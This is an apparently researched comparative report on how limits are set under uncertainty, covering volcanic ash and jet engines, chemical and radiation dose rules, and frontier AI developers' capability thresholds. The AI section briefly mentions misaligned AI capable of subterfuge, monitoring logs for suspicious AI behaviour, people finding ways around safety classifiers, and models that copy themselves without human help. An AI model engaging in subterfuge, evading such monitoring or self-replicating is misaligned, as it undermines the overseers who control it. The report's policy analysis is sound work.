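The engineers who chose 2 milligrams had relied partly on experience of flying through mineral sand. In *The thermal stability of Eyjafjallajökull ash versus turbine ingestion test sands*, Kueppers and colleagues tested whether ash and sand respond to heat in the same way. They compared ash that had fallen near the volcano in May 2010 with two test materials, a crushed quartz sand from an American military standard and a mineral dust from Arizona. They heated samples for 30, 60 or 120 minutes at ten temperatures between 700 and 1,600°C, let them cool, and prodded them with a needle to see whether the grains had stuck together.

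The ash grains began to stick together between 850 and 900°C and had merged into one mass by 1,050°C. Fine Arizona dust did not stick until 1,100°C or merge until 1,200°C, and the quartz sand was only beginning to merge at 1,400°C. Ash can therefore build up in a turbine that is too cool for quartz to stick. Kueppers and colleagues concluded that tests with standard sands could not reliably show how ash would behave in a hot engine, and they called for a limit on dose.

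Song and colleagues later found the same problem with ash from nine volcanoes. On average, the ash became sticky at a temperature 436°C lower than the sand did. These temperatures would probably be different in an engine, where particles heat by thousands of degrees per second and pass through in less than a second. Faster heating raised the sticking temperature in these experiments, but the fastest rate was only 40°C per minute. Still, neither study provides evidence that sand would be a good substitute at faster heating rates.

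The upper reference point was wrong too. In 2010 engineers believed that the engines in 1982 and 1989 had failed in about 2,000 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding of the effects volcanic ash* (Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack, 2016) rechecked the calculations against evidence about the ash clouds and their visibility, and concluded that about 200 milligrams was more plausible. At that concentration, an engine receives a dose of 6 gram-seconds per cubic metre in half a minute.

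### What the 2010 number got right

Both mistakes made ash look safer than it was. The limit still held because 2 milligrams was so far below the concentrations that had stopped engines. Even after the upper estimate fell tenfold, it was a hundred times higher than the limit. The engine makers deserve credit for staying so far below that estimate, but in April 2010 they could not have known how large the margin really was.

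The limit also worked because aircraft rarely spend long in ash. Clarkson and Simpson report that exposures in normal service tend to last no more than a few tens of minutes, so a single flight would usually stay below 6 gram-seconds even at a full 2 milligrams. Most of the air in a zone forecast to have up to 2 milligrams contains much less ash, and some contains none.

The April rule was weaker on repeated flights. An aircraft could make four half-hour crossings at 2 milligrams in a day, reaching 14.4 gram-seconds, without breaking it. Inspections before and after each flight were the main protection against this, and may well have been enough. The later decision to allow 4 milligrams for a limited time also looks sound, since the 2017 declaration permits an hour at that level.

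This verdict depends heavily on one manufacturer, Rolls-Royce, which helped choose the original limit and later supplied much of the evidence about it. Rolls-Royce had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much ash its engines could tolerate, because it would share the blame for a failure. But its declaration covers only its RB211 and Trent engines, and another design might be more vulnerable.

### Europe decides against an engine standard

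In 2012 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked whether new engines should have to meet a standard for volcanic ash. It received 113 comments from 16 organisations, including regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots. EASA's *Volcanic ash ingestion in turbine engines* (2014) sets out its decision not to introduce such a standard.

EASA found no safety reason for a new standard, because airlines were already avoiding dense ash and had a good record. It also considered concentration limits impractical. Ash varies too much between volcanoes, and too little was known about its effects on the rest of the aircraft and the people inside. Pilots had no reliable way to compare the air ahead with a certified limit. Some of those consulted worried that a poorly supported limit would give airlines false confidence. The aircraft maker Embraer objected that more ash-resistant engines would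 burn more fuel every day to protect against a rare event.

An existing European rule already required manufacturers to establish how susceptible their products were to volcanic clouds, but EASA thought it premature to ask them to declare how much ash each product could take. Rolls-Royce made such a declaration three years later, so the agency was probably too pessimistic about what manufacturers could work out. EASA had a stronger case on forecasting, because a tolerance is of little use to an airline that doesn't know how much ash lies ahead.

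In the meantime, EASA still supported avoiding visible ash. The rule is simple, but what a pilot can see depends on the light and the viewing angle. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) puts the lowest visible concentration between about 0.01 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre, depending on conditions. A pilot who follows the rule may therefore avoid harmless haze at noon but fly into much denser ash at night.

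### Forecasts with probabilities

On 27 November 2025 the advisory centres in London and Toulouse began issuing a new kind of forecast, meant to let airlines use engine tolerances instead of visibility. It divides the atmosphere into 12 layers, each 5,000 feet deep, with grid points a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 kilometres from north to south). For each point, at three-hour steps over the next 24 hours, it gives airlines the expected ash concentration and the probability of exceeding each of four levels: 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre.

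The probability is the share of forecast runs in which the ash exceeds that level. London uses 18 weather scenarios, according to the Met Office's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA) Forecasts*, so if nine of them put more than 2 milligrams at a given location, the probability there is 50 percent. This method captures uncertainty about the wind better than uncertainty about the volcano. If all 18 runs start with the same wrong estimate of how much ash the volcano is emitting, they can all be wrong. ICAO wants volcano observatories to report ranges for values such as the height of the ash cloud, so that forecasters can include this uncertainty too.

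An airline can add up the forecast ash dose along a planned route and compare it with what its engines can tolerate. Suppose a flight spends 30 minutes in air with a forecast between 0.2 and 2 milligrams. Under Clarkson and Simpson's proposed method, the planner assumes 2 milligrams throughout, so the dose is 0.002 grams × 1,800 seconds, or 3.6 gram-seconds. Doses accumulate across flights, so after four such flights the engine has reached its limit of 14.4 gram-seconds and needs an inspection. Using the top of the forecast range usually overstates the dose, which gives some protection if the forecast is too low.

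The new levels don't quite match the one tolerance that ICAO describes. Rolls-Royce's declaration stops at 4 milligrams per cubic metre, but the forecast gives the probabilities of exceeding 2 and 5. An airline can check whether the expected concentration at each point is below 4, but the forecast doesn't give the probability of exceeding that level.

An airline with a declared tolerance also needs its national regulator's permission to fly through ash. Airlines without a declared tolerance can still use the forecasts to avoid ash more precisely, perhaps with smaller buffers around it.

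The forecasts had their first real trial four days before the official launch, when Hayli Gubbi in Ethiopia erupted and sent ash up to 50,000 feet. Toulouse issued the new forecasts, and London's model gave largely consistent results, according to ICAO's *Combined APAC VAAC Management Report* (2026). This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with measured ash. The cloud then drifted into the area covered by Tokyo, which will not offer the service until after a system upgrade due to finish in early 2028.

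ICAO's recommendation has applied to all nine centres since 26 November 2026. In *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA) Concentration Information Service*, Shelton-Mur and Burch (2026) expect it to become a binding standard in November 2030. In July 2026 only London and Toulouse had a fully operational service. Darwin and Wellington planned to join them in November, while Buenos Aires, Montreal and Washington were developing theirs. For now the forecasts cover only "significant" clouds, meaning those with a widespread impact on aviation, and in July each centre was still working out which clouds qualify.

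The Met Office's *Clearing the air* (2025) estimates that a repeat of the Eyjafjallajökull eruption would now cause half the disruption of April 2010. The Met Office announced the figure in a press release for its own new service, without showing the calculation. In April 2010, Europe also began by closing its airspace to any ash at all, so some of the improvement would come from the bands and airline safety cases that regulators had introduced by 2011. The rest would depend on how many airlines have both a declared engine tolerance and permission to use it.

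## How do other fields set limits without knowing the safe dose?

Engine makers chose the safety margin behind the 2010 ash limit by judgement, in a few days. Toxicologists have to choose a margin for every chemical they assess, so they use a standard procedure.

### Dividing by 100

Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a chemical and compare them with a control group that gets none. The highest tested dose without a significant increase in harm is called the "no-observed-adverse-effect level". To set a limit for people, toxicologists divide this dose by an uncertainty factor for each important gap in their knowledge. They usually divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

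Suppose the no-observed-harm level in rats is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 10 twice gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, so a 70-kilogram adult could take in 7 milligrams a day. This calculation doesn't require knowing the shape of the dose-response curve between 0.1 and 10 milligrams per kilogram.

The divisor grows when the evidence is poor. *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump, 1984) cites a National Academy of Sciences committee that recommended in 1977 dividing by 10 if there were good long-term studies of people, by 100 if there were good long-term studies of animals only, and by 1,000 if even the animal data were scanty. Better research could therefore raise a chemical's limit tenfold.

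These round numbers are the method's most obvious weakness. Crump suspects that regulators needed a working rule and that 100 seemed prudent. He adds that our having ten fingers "undoubtedly played a role". The method also assumes that harm has a threshold and that dividing by 100 gets below it. If there is no threshold, some people will be harmed at the limit. The method doesn't estimate how many, so a regulator can't compare the harm with the cost of a stricter limit.

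By coincidence, the ash limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre was also about a hundredth of the concentration now thought to have stopped the engines in 1982 and 1989. Toxicologists would probably have wanted a wider margin, because they normally start from a dose that caused no observed harm. When even the lowest dose tested was harmful, they often divide by another factor of up to 10.

### Why a small study makes a chemical look safer

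Whether researchers observe harm at a given dose depends partly on how many animals they test. In an example from Crump, rats that eat a chemical average 18.4 grams of liver fat, compared with 15.1 grams in the control group, and individual rats vary widely (the standard deviation is 10 grams). With 100 rats in each group, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2 percent of the time, so toxicologists would call the dose harmful. With 25 rats in each group, chance would produce it about 25 percent of the time, so the same dose could pass as the no-observed-harm level.

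A company that pays for a large study is therefore more likely to get a strict limit. Crump calls this a "topsy-turvy state of affairs". This problem forced regulators to set minimum study sizes, and many companies then used exactly the minimum. An AI developer has the same incentive to test less thoroughly if it can treat a failure to find a dangerous ability as evidence that the model lacks it, because a less thorough test is more likely to find nothing.

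The no-observed-harm level must also be one of the doses tested. Crump describes a company whose animals lost weight at every dose, apparently because the chemical made their food taste bad. Since no dose was free of the effect, the regulator made the company run another two-year study at lower doses. The new results fell on the curve the first study had already shown.

Crump's alternative, the benchmark dose, uses the whole curve. A toxicologist fits a curve to the results from all the groups and finds the dose at which harm rises by a chosen amount, such as 1 or 10 percent. For harms that an animal either has or doesn't have, Crump measures the rise as

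extra risk = (P(*d*) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

where P(*d*) is the probability of harm at dose *d*. This is the share of otherwise healthy animals that the dose would harm. Because the data are uncertain, the toxicologist takes the lower confidence limit for that dose rather than the best estimate.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 animals fall ill at 50 milligrams and none fall ill in the control group. A simple curve, P(*d*) = 1 − e^(−*qd*), fits these results when *q* is about 0.0045. On this curve, 10 percent of the animals would fall ill at about 24 milligrams, and the 95 percent lower confidence limit on that dose is about 17. If only 25 animals had received the 50 milligrams and five had fallen ill, the curve would be the same, but the lower limit would drop to about 12. Dividing by 100 gives permitted doses of 0.17 and 0.12 milligrams, so with this method the larger study gives the higher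 limit. Neither study has a no-observed-harm level, because the only dose tested was harmful, so the older method would have to divide that dose by an extra factor of up to 10.

Regulators still need judgement to use the benchmark dose. The dose may harm up to a tenth of the animals, so they have to divide it by uncertainty factors. They also have to choose the benchmark. Using 1 percent instead of 10 in the example would cut the permitted dose about tenfold, as much as adding another uncertainty factor. Crump prefers a figure near 10 percent because typical studies can measure an increase of that size, so different curves give similar doses at that level.

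The scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) compared the two methods and judged the benchmark dose scientifically more advanced. But some data are too sparse to support a curve, and EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* includes a flowchart for deciding whether fitting one is feasible.

### A straight line down to zero

Dividing by 100 makes little sense if every dose does some harm. A National Academies report contrasts the safety factors used for chemicals with the approach used for radiation. Radiation scientists measure harm at high doses and extend the curve down to doses where they have no data. Much of the evidence comes from atomic bomb survivors. Under the linear no-threshold model, the extension is a straight line that reaches zero harm only at zero dose.

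Specialists commonly use a slope of about 5 percent per sievert, meaning that a dose of one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, so

0.001 × 5 percent = 0.005 percent

or one chance in 20,000. One millisievert is also 100 millirem, the American yearly limit for a member of the public. Someone who received it every year for 70 years would have an added risk of 0.35 percent, which matches the NRC's estimate that such exposure raises the risk from 20 to 20.35 percent.

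Health records can't confirm such a small effect. For a million people who each receive one millisievert, the model predicts 50 extra deaths. About 200,000 of the million would die of solid cancers anyway, and that total would typically vary by about 400 by chance. Researchers would have to compare two groups of roughly 500 million people each to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting the extra deaths.

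Critics of the straight line point out that nobody has observed it at low doses. The bomb survivors received their doses almost at once, whereas people who work at or live near nuclear plants receive theirs slowly. Cells can repair damaged DNA, and they may adapt to low doses. The NRC accepts that the margin of error at these doses includes zero harm. Some who petitioned the agency in 2015 went further and argued that a little radiation is good for people.

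Defenders reply that the margin of error includes zero harm but also more harm than the line predicts. The bomb survivors' cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray (equivalent to 100 millisieverts for the gamma rays that gave them most of their dose). Below that, chance and small biases hide any effect, so failing to detect harm there doesn't show that there is none. Cells repair damage efficiently but imperfectly, and the usual slope already allows for some repair, since it is about half the slope seen at high doses. The NRC found in 2021 that no major scientific advisory body supported basing regulation on the claimed benefits of low doses.

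According to a 2020 analysis cited by the NRC, any threshold below which radiation does not cause cancer would be no higher than 10 millisieverts. That is a fifth of the annual limit for American radiation workers, so even if a threshold exists, it gives no reason to relax that limit. A dose of one millisievert, the limit for the public, could still be harmless. Assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no threshold, seems the best available approach, but it is unproven at one millisievert.

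### As low as reasonably achievable

If every dose carries some risk, a dose below the legal limit can still do harm. Radiation protection therefore adds a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). An operator below the limit must keep reducing doses until further reductions would cost too much for the benefit.

The limit on reasonable spending to reduce radiation exposure can be set in dollars. *FYI*, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided as an example. A person-rem is one rem (10 millisieverts) received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, avoiding one person-rem prevents 0.0005 deaths, so $5,200 per person-rem works out to about $10 million per death prevented. By this standard, a shield that spares ten workers a tenth of a rem each is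 worth buying for $5,000 but not for $50,000.

In practice, operators have used their own figures, which the NRC says vary widely and generally far exceed its published value. Operators also feared that an inspector might disagree about what was reasonable, so cutting the dose was often safer for them than arguing that it was low enough.

### Where the American reconsideration stands

The May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rules.

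The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, was the first to move away from ALARA, although early accounts conflicted. Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had initialled a memo on 9 January dropping the standard. A week later a spokesperson denied that the department had removed or changed it "as of now", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*. By late July the department had stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott (2026) in the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

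The NRC's own proposal, announced on 1 July, keeps the straight line as the best available model but drops ALARA (NRC, 2026). The agency rejected a simple pass-or-fail limit because there is no agreed threshold for cancer. Instead, operators would have to take stronger protective measures as doses passed a series of fixed levels below the legal limit. This resembles the bands that Europe adopted for ash.

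The general dose limits would stay the same, but the NRC would allow some exceptions. A facility with adequate controls could apply for a higher public limit, case by case. Workers could exceed some yearly limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit. Existing protection programmes would still comply, so operators could keep reducing doses if they wanted to.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity", McDermott reports. Opponents think doses will rise. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the agency's proposal to remove ALARA also reaffirms the science behind it. Diana DeGette, a Democratic member of Congress, had defended ALARA as "a foundational safeguard" after the Energy Department's decision, according to E&E News' *NRC considers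 eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

The opponents have a point. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, a cheap reduction in dose is worth making even far below the legal limit, and the proposal would no longer require it. The NRC has good evidence that operators overspent, but it could have addressed this by telling inspectors to accept spending of $5,200 per person-rem avoided as enough. The agency says that clarifying ALARA would not bring lasting change. That may be true of another statement about what "reasonable" means, but it is a less convincing objection to a fixed price.

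The rule is not yet final. Public comments closed on 31 August. On 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the agency's own planning dates, listed 17 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. That was about seven weeks later than the date listed in July, 31 December 2026. In early December, *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis' nuclear energy blog, listed other final NRC rules from October and November but none on radiation protection. American nuclear plants must still follow both the dose limits and ALARA.

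### Zero tolerance and better chemistry

In 1958 Congress chose a simpler rule for cancer-causing chemicals in food. The Delaney Clause prohibited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, regardless of dose. Congress applied the same rule to colourings in 1960.

This was reasonable at the time, because scientists had no accepted way to estimate the cancer risk from a small dose and suspected that no dose was safe. If every dose does some harm and the only benefit is more brightly coloured sweets, the best limit is zero. The rule also left companies little room to argue about how much cancer was acceptable.

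But the clause could cover only amounts that someone could detect, so it became stricter as detection improved, without a vote in Congress. In 1958 chemists typically measured residues in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per billion, and sometimes parts per trillion. The change from parts per million to parts per billion made the rule a thousand times stricter. If a food contained five parts per billion of a carcinogen, a laboratory that could detect one part per million would report that the food was clean, but a laboratory that could detect one part per billion would report a violation.

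In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give animals carcinogenic drugs as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. One such drug was DES, a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster. In the early 1970s more sensitive methods, including radioactive tracers, found DES in cattle livers. After a long legal fight, the FDA banned its use in livestock in 1979. In 1987 the agency replaced zero with an explicit risk threshold for such drugs, redefining "no residue" as an amount with a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million.

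Regulators tried to make similar exceptions elsewhere, and courts initially allowed them some discretion. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), a federal appeals court said that the FDA could disregard a negligible amount of a chemical that might pass from a plastic bottle into a drink. The FDA later tried to approve two dyes for external use even though they caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk to people at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the same court accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled that the law did not allow an exception.

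Pesticides caused more trouble because the law treated the same residue in two ways. On raw food, regulators could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. If processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, it counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. A residue could be legal on a tomato but illegal in tomato paste. In 1987 the National Research Council called this the "Delaney paradox" and warned that the clause could keep a new, weakly carcinogenic pesticide off the market while older, more dangerous products stayed in use.

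The Environmental Protection Agency responded by exempting pesticides with a negligible cancer risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court struck down the exemption and said only Congress could change the rule. Congress did so in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. Raw and processed foods must now meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposure to the pesticide, including through drinking water and use at home.

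The 1996 law also added a tenfold safety factor to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different factor would be safe. With that factor, the permitted dose in the earlier example would fall from 0.1 milligrams to 0.01. For pesticides that may cause cancer at any dose, the agency generally aims for a lifetime risk of about one in a million. A person who received the full public limit of radiation every year for 70 years would have an added risk of about 3,500 in a million, though few people receive anything close to that dose, partly because ALARA keeps doses well below the limit. Two agencies can both assume a straight line between dose and risk and still choose very different limits, because the line does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

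The Delaney Clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, though the agency said that the way it does so in rats does not occur in people. The clause made up for missing knowledge about low doses in 1958, but in this case it prevented regulators from using what they had since learned.

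Uncertainty factors, the benchmark dose and the straight line all require experiments or health records that cover at least part of the dose range. Zero tolerance requires only evidence that the hazard exists and a way to detect it, so it is the easiest rule to adopt when little else is known.

| Method | What regulators need to know | What they assume in place of knowledge | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
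| No-observed-harm level divided by uncertainty factors | A tested dose at which a study found no significant harm | Harm has a threshold, and the factors are large enough to get below it | Too high if the study was small or there is no threshold; too low if people are no more sensitive than the animals |
| Benchmark dose divided by uncertainty factors | Enough results to fit a curve | The curve holds near the tested doses, and the factors cover the rest | Usually too low when data are poor; too high if the factors miss a sensitive group |
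| Straight line, with doses as low as reasonably achievable | The amount of harm at high doses, and the cost of reducing the dose | Each unit of dose does the same harm all the way down to zero | Too strict if low doses are harmless or operators ignore cost; too lax if low doses do more harm than the line predicts |
| Zero tolerance | Whether the substance can cause harm at any dose, and whether it is present | Any detectable amount is unacceptable | Usually too strict, and stricter as instruments improve; too lax if harmful amounts escape detection |

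## Which capability thresholds do AI developers use now?

AI developers mostly state their capability thresholds as descriptions of what a model could do or help someone do, whereas limits on ash, chemicals and radiation are numbers with units. Each company chooses its own wording.

Anthropic uses version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, to revise the framework to cover the company's newer safeguards for training. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a way to codify those safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version,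 and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

### The wording side by side

Some of these thresholds are defined by an ability, meaning something the model can do by itself. Others are defined by uplift, which is how much the model raises a particular kind of person's chance of doing harm. A threshold can also be defined by an outcome, such as an attack with mass casualties, or by a rate of progress in AI research. The table gives shortened wording for each threshold, with its type in italics.

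| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage (*uplift*). Separately, stands in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to create a novel weapon (*uplift*) | No threshold | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (*ability*), or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of AI (*rate*) |
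| OpenAI, "High" | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat (*uplift*) | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws (*ability*) | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant (*uplift*) |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat (*uplift*), or completes the whole process with lab equipment and no people (*ability*) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal (*ability*) | A superhuman AI research scientist (*ability*), or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months (*rate*) |
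| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" (*uplift and outcome*) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" (*uplift and outcome*) | AI progress runs substantially faster than in the past (*rate*), or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost (*ability*) |
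| Meta | Contributes substantially to the spread of known weapons or the development of new ones, in scenarios that specify the attackers' skill (*outcome and uplift*) | Contributes substantially to break-ins, attacks through unknown flaws, or mass scams that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss (*outcome*) | No separate threshold. Counts as an ability that could make new dangers appear faster than Meta can test for them |

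OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm.

The companies also have thresholds outside these three areas. Google DeepMind has one for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic has one for misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. It depends partly on exposure, so the same model could be below it in a chat window and above it when running a laboratory's computers.

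### What an uplift threshold compares

A company can test an ability fairly directly by giving the model the task. To measure uplift, it also needs a baseline for what the same person could do without the model. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Those models were already some help with science, so the same new model should show a little less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against OpenAI's.

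Both baselines stay fixed as technology improves. If a company instead compared each new model with the best one already on the market, each might add only a little, and models could gradually reach a dangerous level without any of them crossing the threshold.

The kind of user matters as much as the baseline. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Its higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, trying to make a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model could greatly help the first group without helping the second, which already knows most of what the model could teach it.

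Outcome thresholds are the hardest to test because the outcome depends on more than the model. Meta uses them anyway because the catastrophes it wants to prevent will change less than its models' abilities. It works backwards from each catastrophe to the scenarios that could cause it, then to the abilities each scenario requires. Its evaluators still test for abilities and uplift, but they must also judge how much these would contribute to a catastrophe.

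### Twice the usual rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research would be met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff for no more than five times the cost. It would also be met if there were a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate does much more than double the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so AI developers who achieved that in one year would be progressing at double the usual rate. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

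Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the second is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

The second comparison matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, reasoning that a steady trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement.

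It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. "Plausible" is a sensible standard because a company that is hiring, buying chips and using AI all at once could probably never prove how much each contributed. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time test scores reveal faster progress, the research behind it has already taken place. A company that waited for the scores would add its safeguards too late. However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, especially when the company keeps some of its forecasts private. Airlines made a similar complaint about ash forecasts in May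 2010. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected.

OpenAI's threshold for the rate of progress is much higher than Anthropic's doubling. It is the same progress in a fifth of the time, or five times the speed. On Anthropic's example baseline, that would be a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently, but no plausible conversion would make the two thresholds equal. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially", which could mean either a doubling or a fivefold increase.

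### One model and four frameworks

A hypothetical model can break into reasonably well-defended company networks without human help. It has also tripled the pace of AI progress compared with every company's baseline, but it gives novices no useful help with weapons.

This model would cross OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks. Its effect on research would probably also put it above High for self-improvement, but tripling the pace is short of the fivefold increase that counts as Critical. The break-ins would cross no threshold at Anthropic, because its table has no row for cyberattacks. The tripled pace would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which requires the most demanding measures in the policy.

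Meta would ask whether the break-ins could cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and whether advanced AI made them much cheaper or faster. If each attack were as slow and expensive as hiring skilled hackers, the model might stay below Meta's threshold. The faster research would matter if new abilities were emerging faster than Meta could evaluate them. Google DeepMind would judge the cyberattacks by how much expected harm its staff thought the model added, and tripling the speed of research would presumably count as substantial acceleration.

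So OpenAI would mostly have to protect the public from the model's users, while Anthropic would mostly have to watch what the model did inside the company. Both concerns are reasonable. They differ because of what each company chose to put in its policy, not because the same model would be dangerous in different ways at the two companies.

### What happens when a model crosses

OpenAI and Meta require safeguards before the general release of a model that reaches their High threshold. Meta's safeguards must reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. For biological and chemical dangers, OpenAI requires tighter security and protections against misuse. For cyberattacks, it also requires protections against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires only tighter security. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model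 that has reached one of its thresholds.

OpenAI's Critical thresholds also apply to development, which must halt until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The rule therefore requires a pause only if the company has not specified them in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level, based on its cyberattack capability.

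Meta would continue developing a Critical model only if catastrophic risks were "within acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. It would also restrict access to the model's weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The condition "commercially practicable" gives Meta wide discretion, since almost any strong security measure slows down the researchers who have to work with it.

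Anthropic's table lists what the company plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. For the lower weapons threshold, the company plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. For novel weapons, it would extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection.

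The plan for automated research is longer:

- run ambitious "moonshot" security projects
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- test its models systematically for misaligned behaviour
- become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined
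- publish reports on all of this and have at least one outside expert review them

Nothing in this list commits Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. The industry column is stricter and would require a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic writes of these industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it promises delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Anthropic's thresholds therefore mostly trigger work and disclosure, while OpenAI's can, at least on paper, trigger a halt.

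### How the companies chose the levels

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, not possible in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A group of senior staff then approves the scenarios behind each threshold. Meta uses four similar criteria and holds workshops with experts to develop its scenarios.

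The criteria help a company choose which dangers to track, but they can't determine where to set the threshold. For example, nobody could derive from them that OpenAI's figure for research should be a fifth of the 2024 time instead of a third or a tenth. Meta acknowledges "considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI will develop, and accepts that it can't have anticipated every scenario.

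Anthropic has been unusually open about this difficulty. Its first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level first considered, didn't justify those safeguards. It explained that it had been trying "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". Regulators similarly set a limit for volcanic ash in April 2010 while the dangerous level was still uncertain.

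The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to design its tests with a sixfold safety buffer, so that they would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Toxicologists don't know the right margin either, but they still use a hundredfold one. Even if sixfold was wrong, uncertainty about the right size was a poor reason to drop the numerical buffer.

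The newer thresholds have not been easy to apply either. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it revised the definition of accelerated progress in July, it added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

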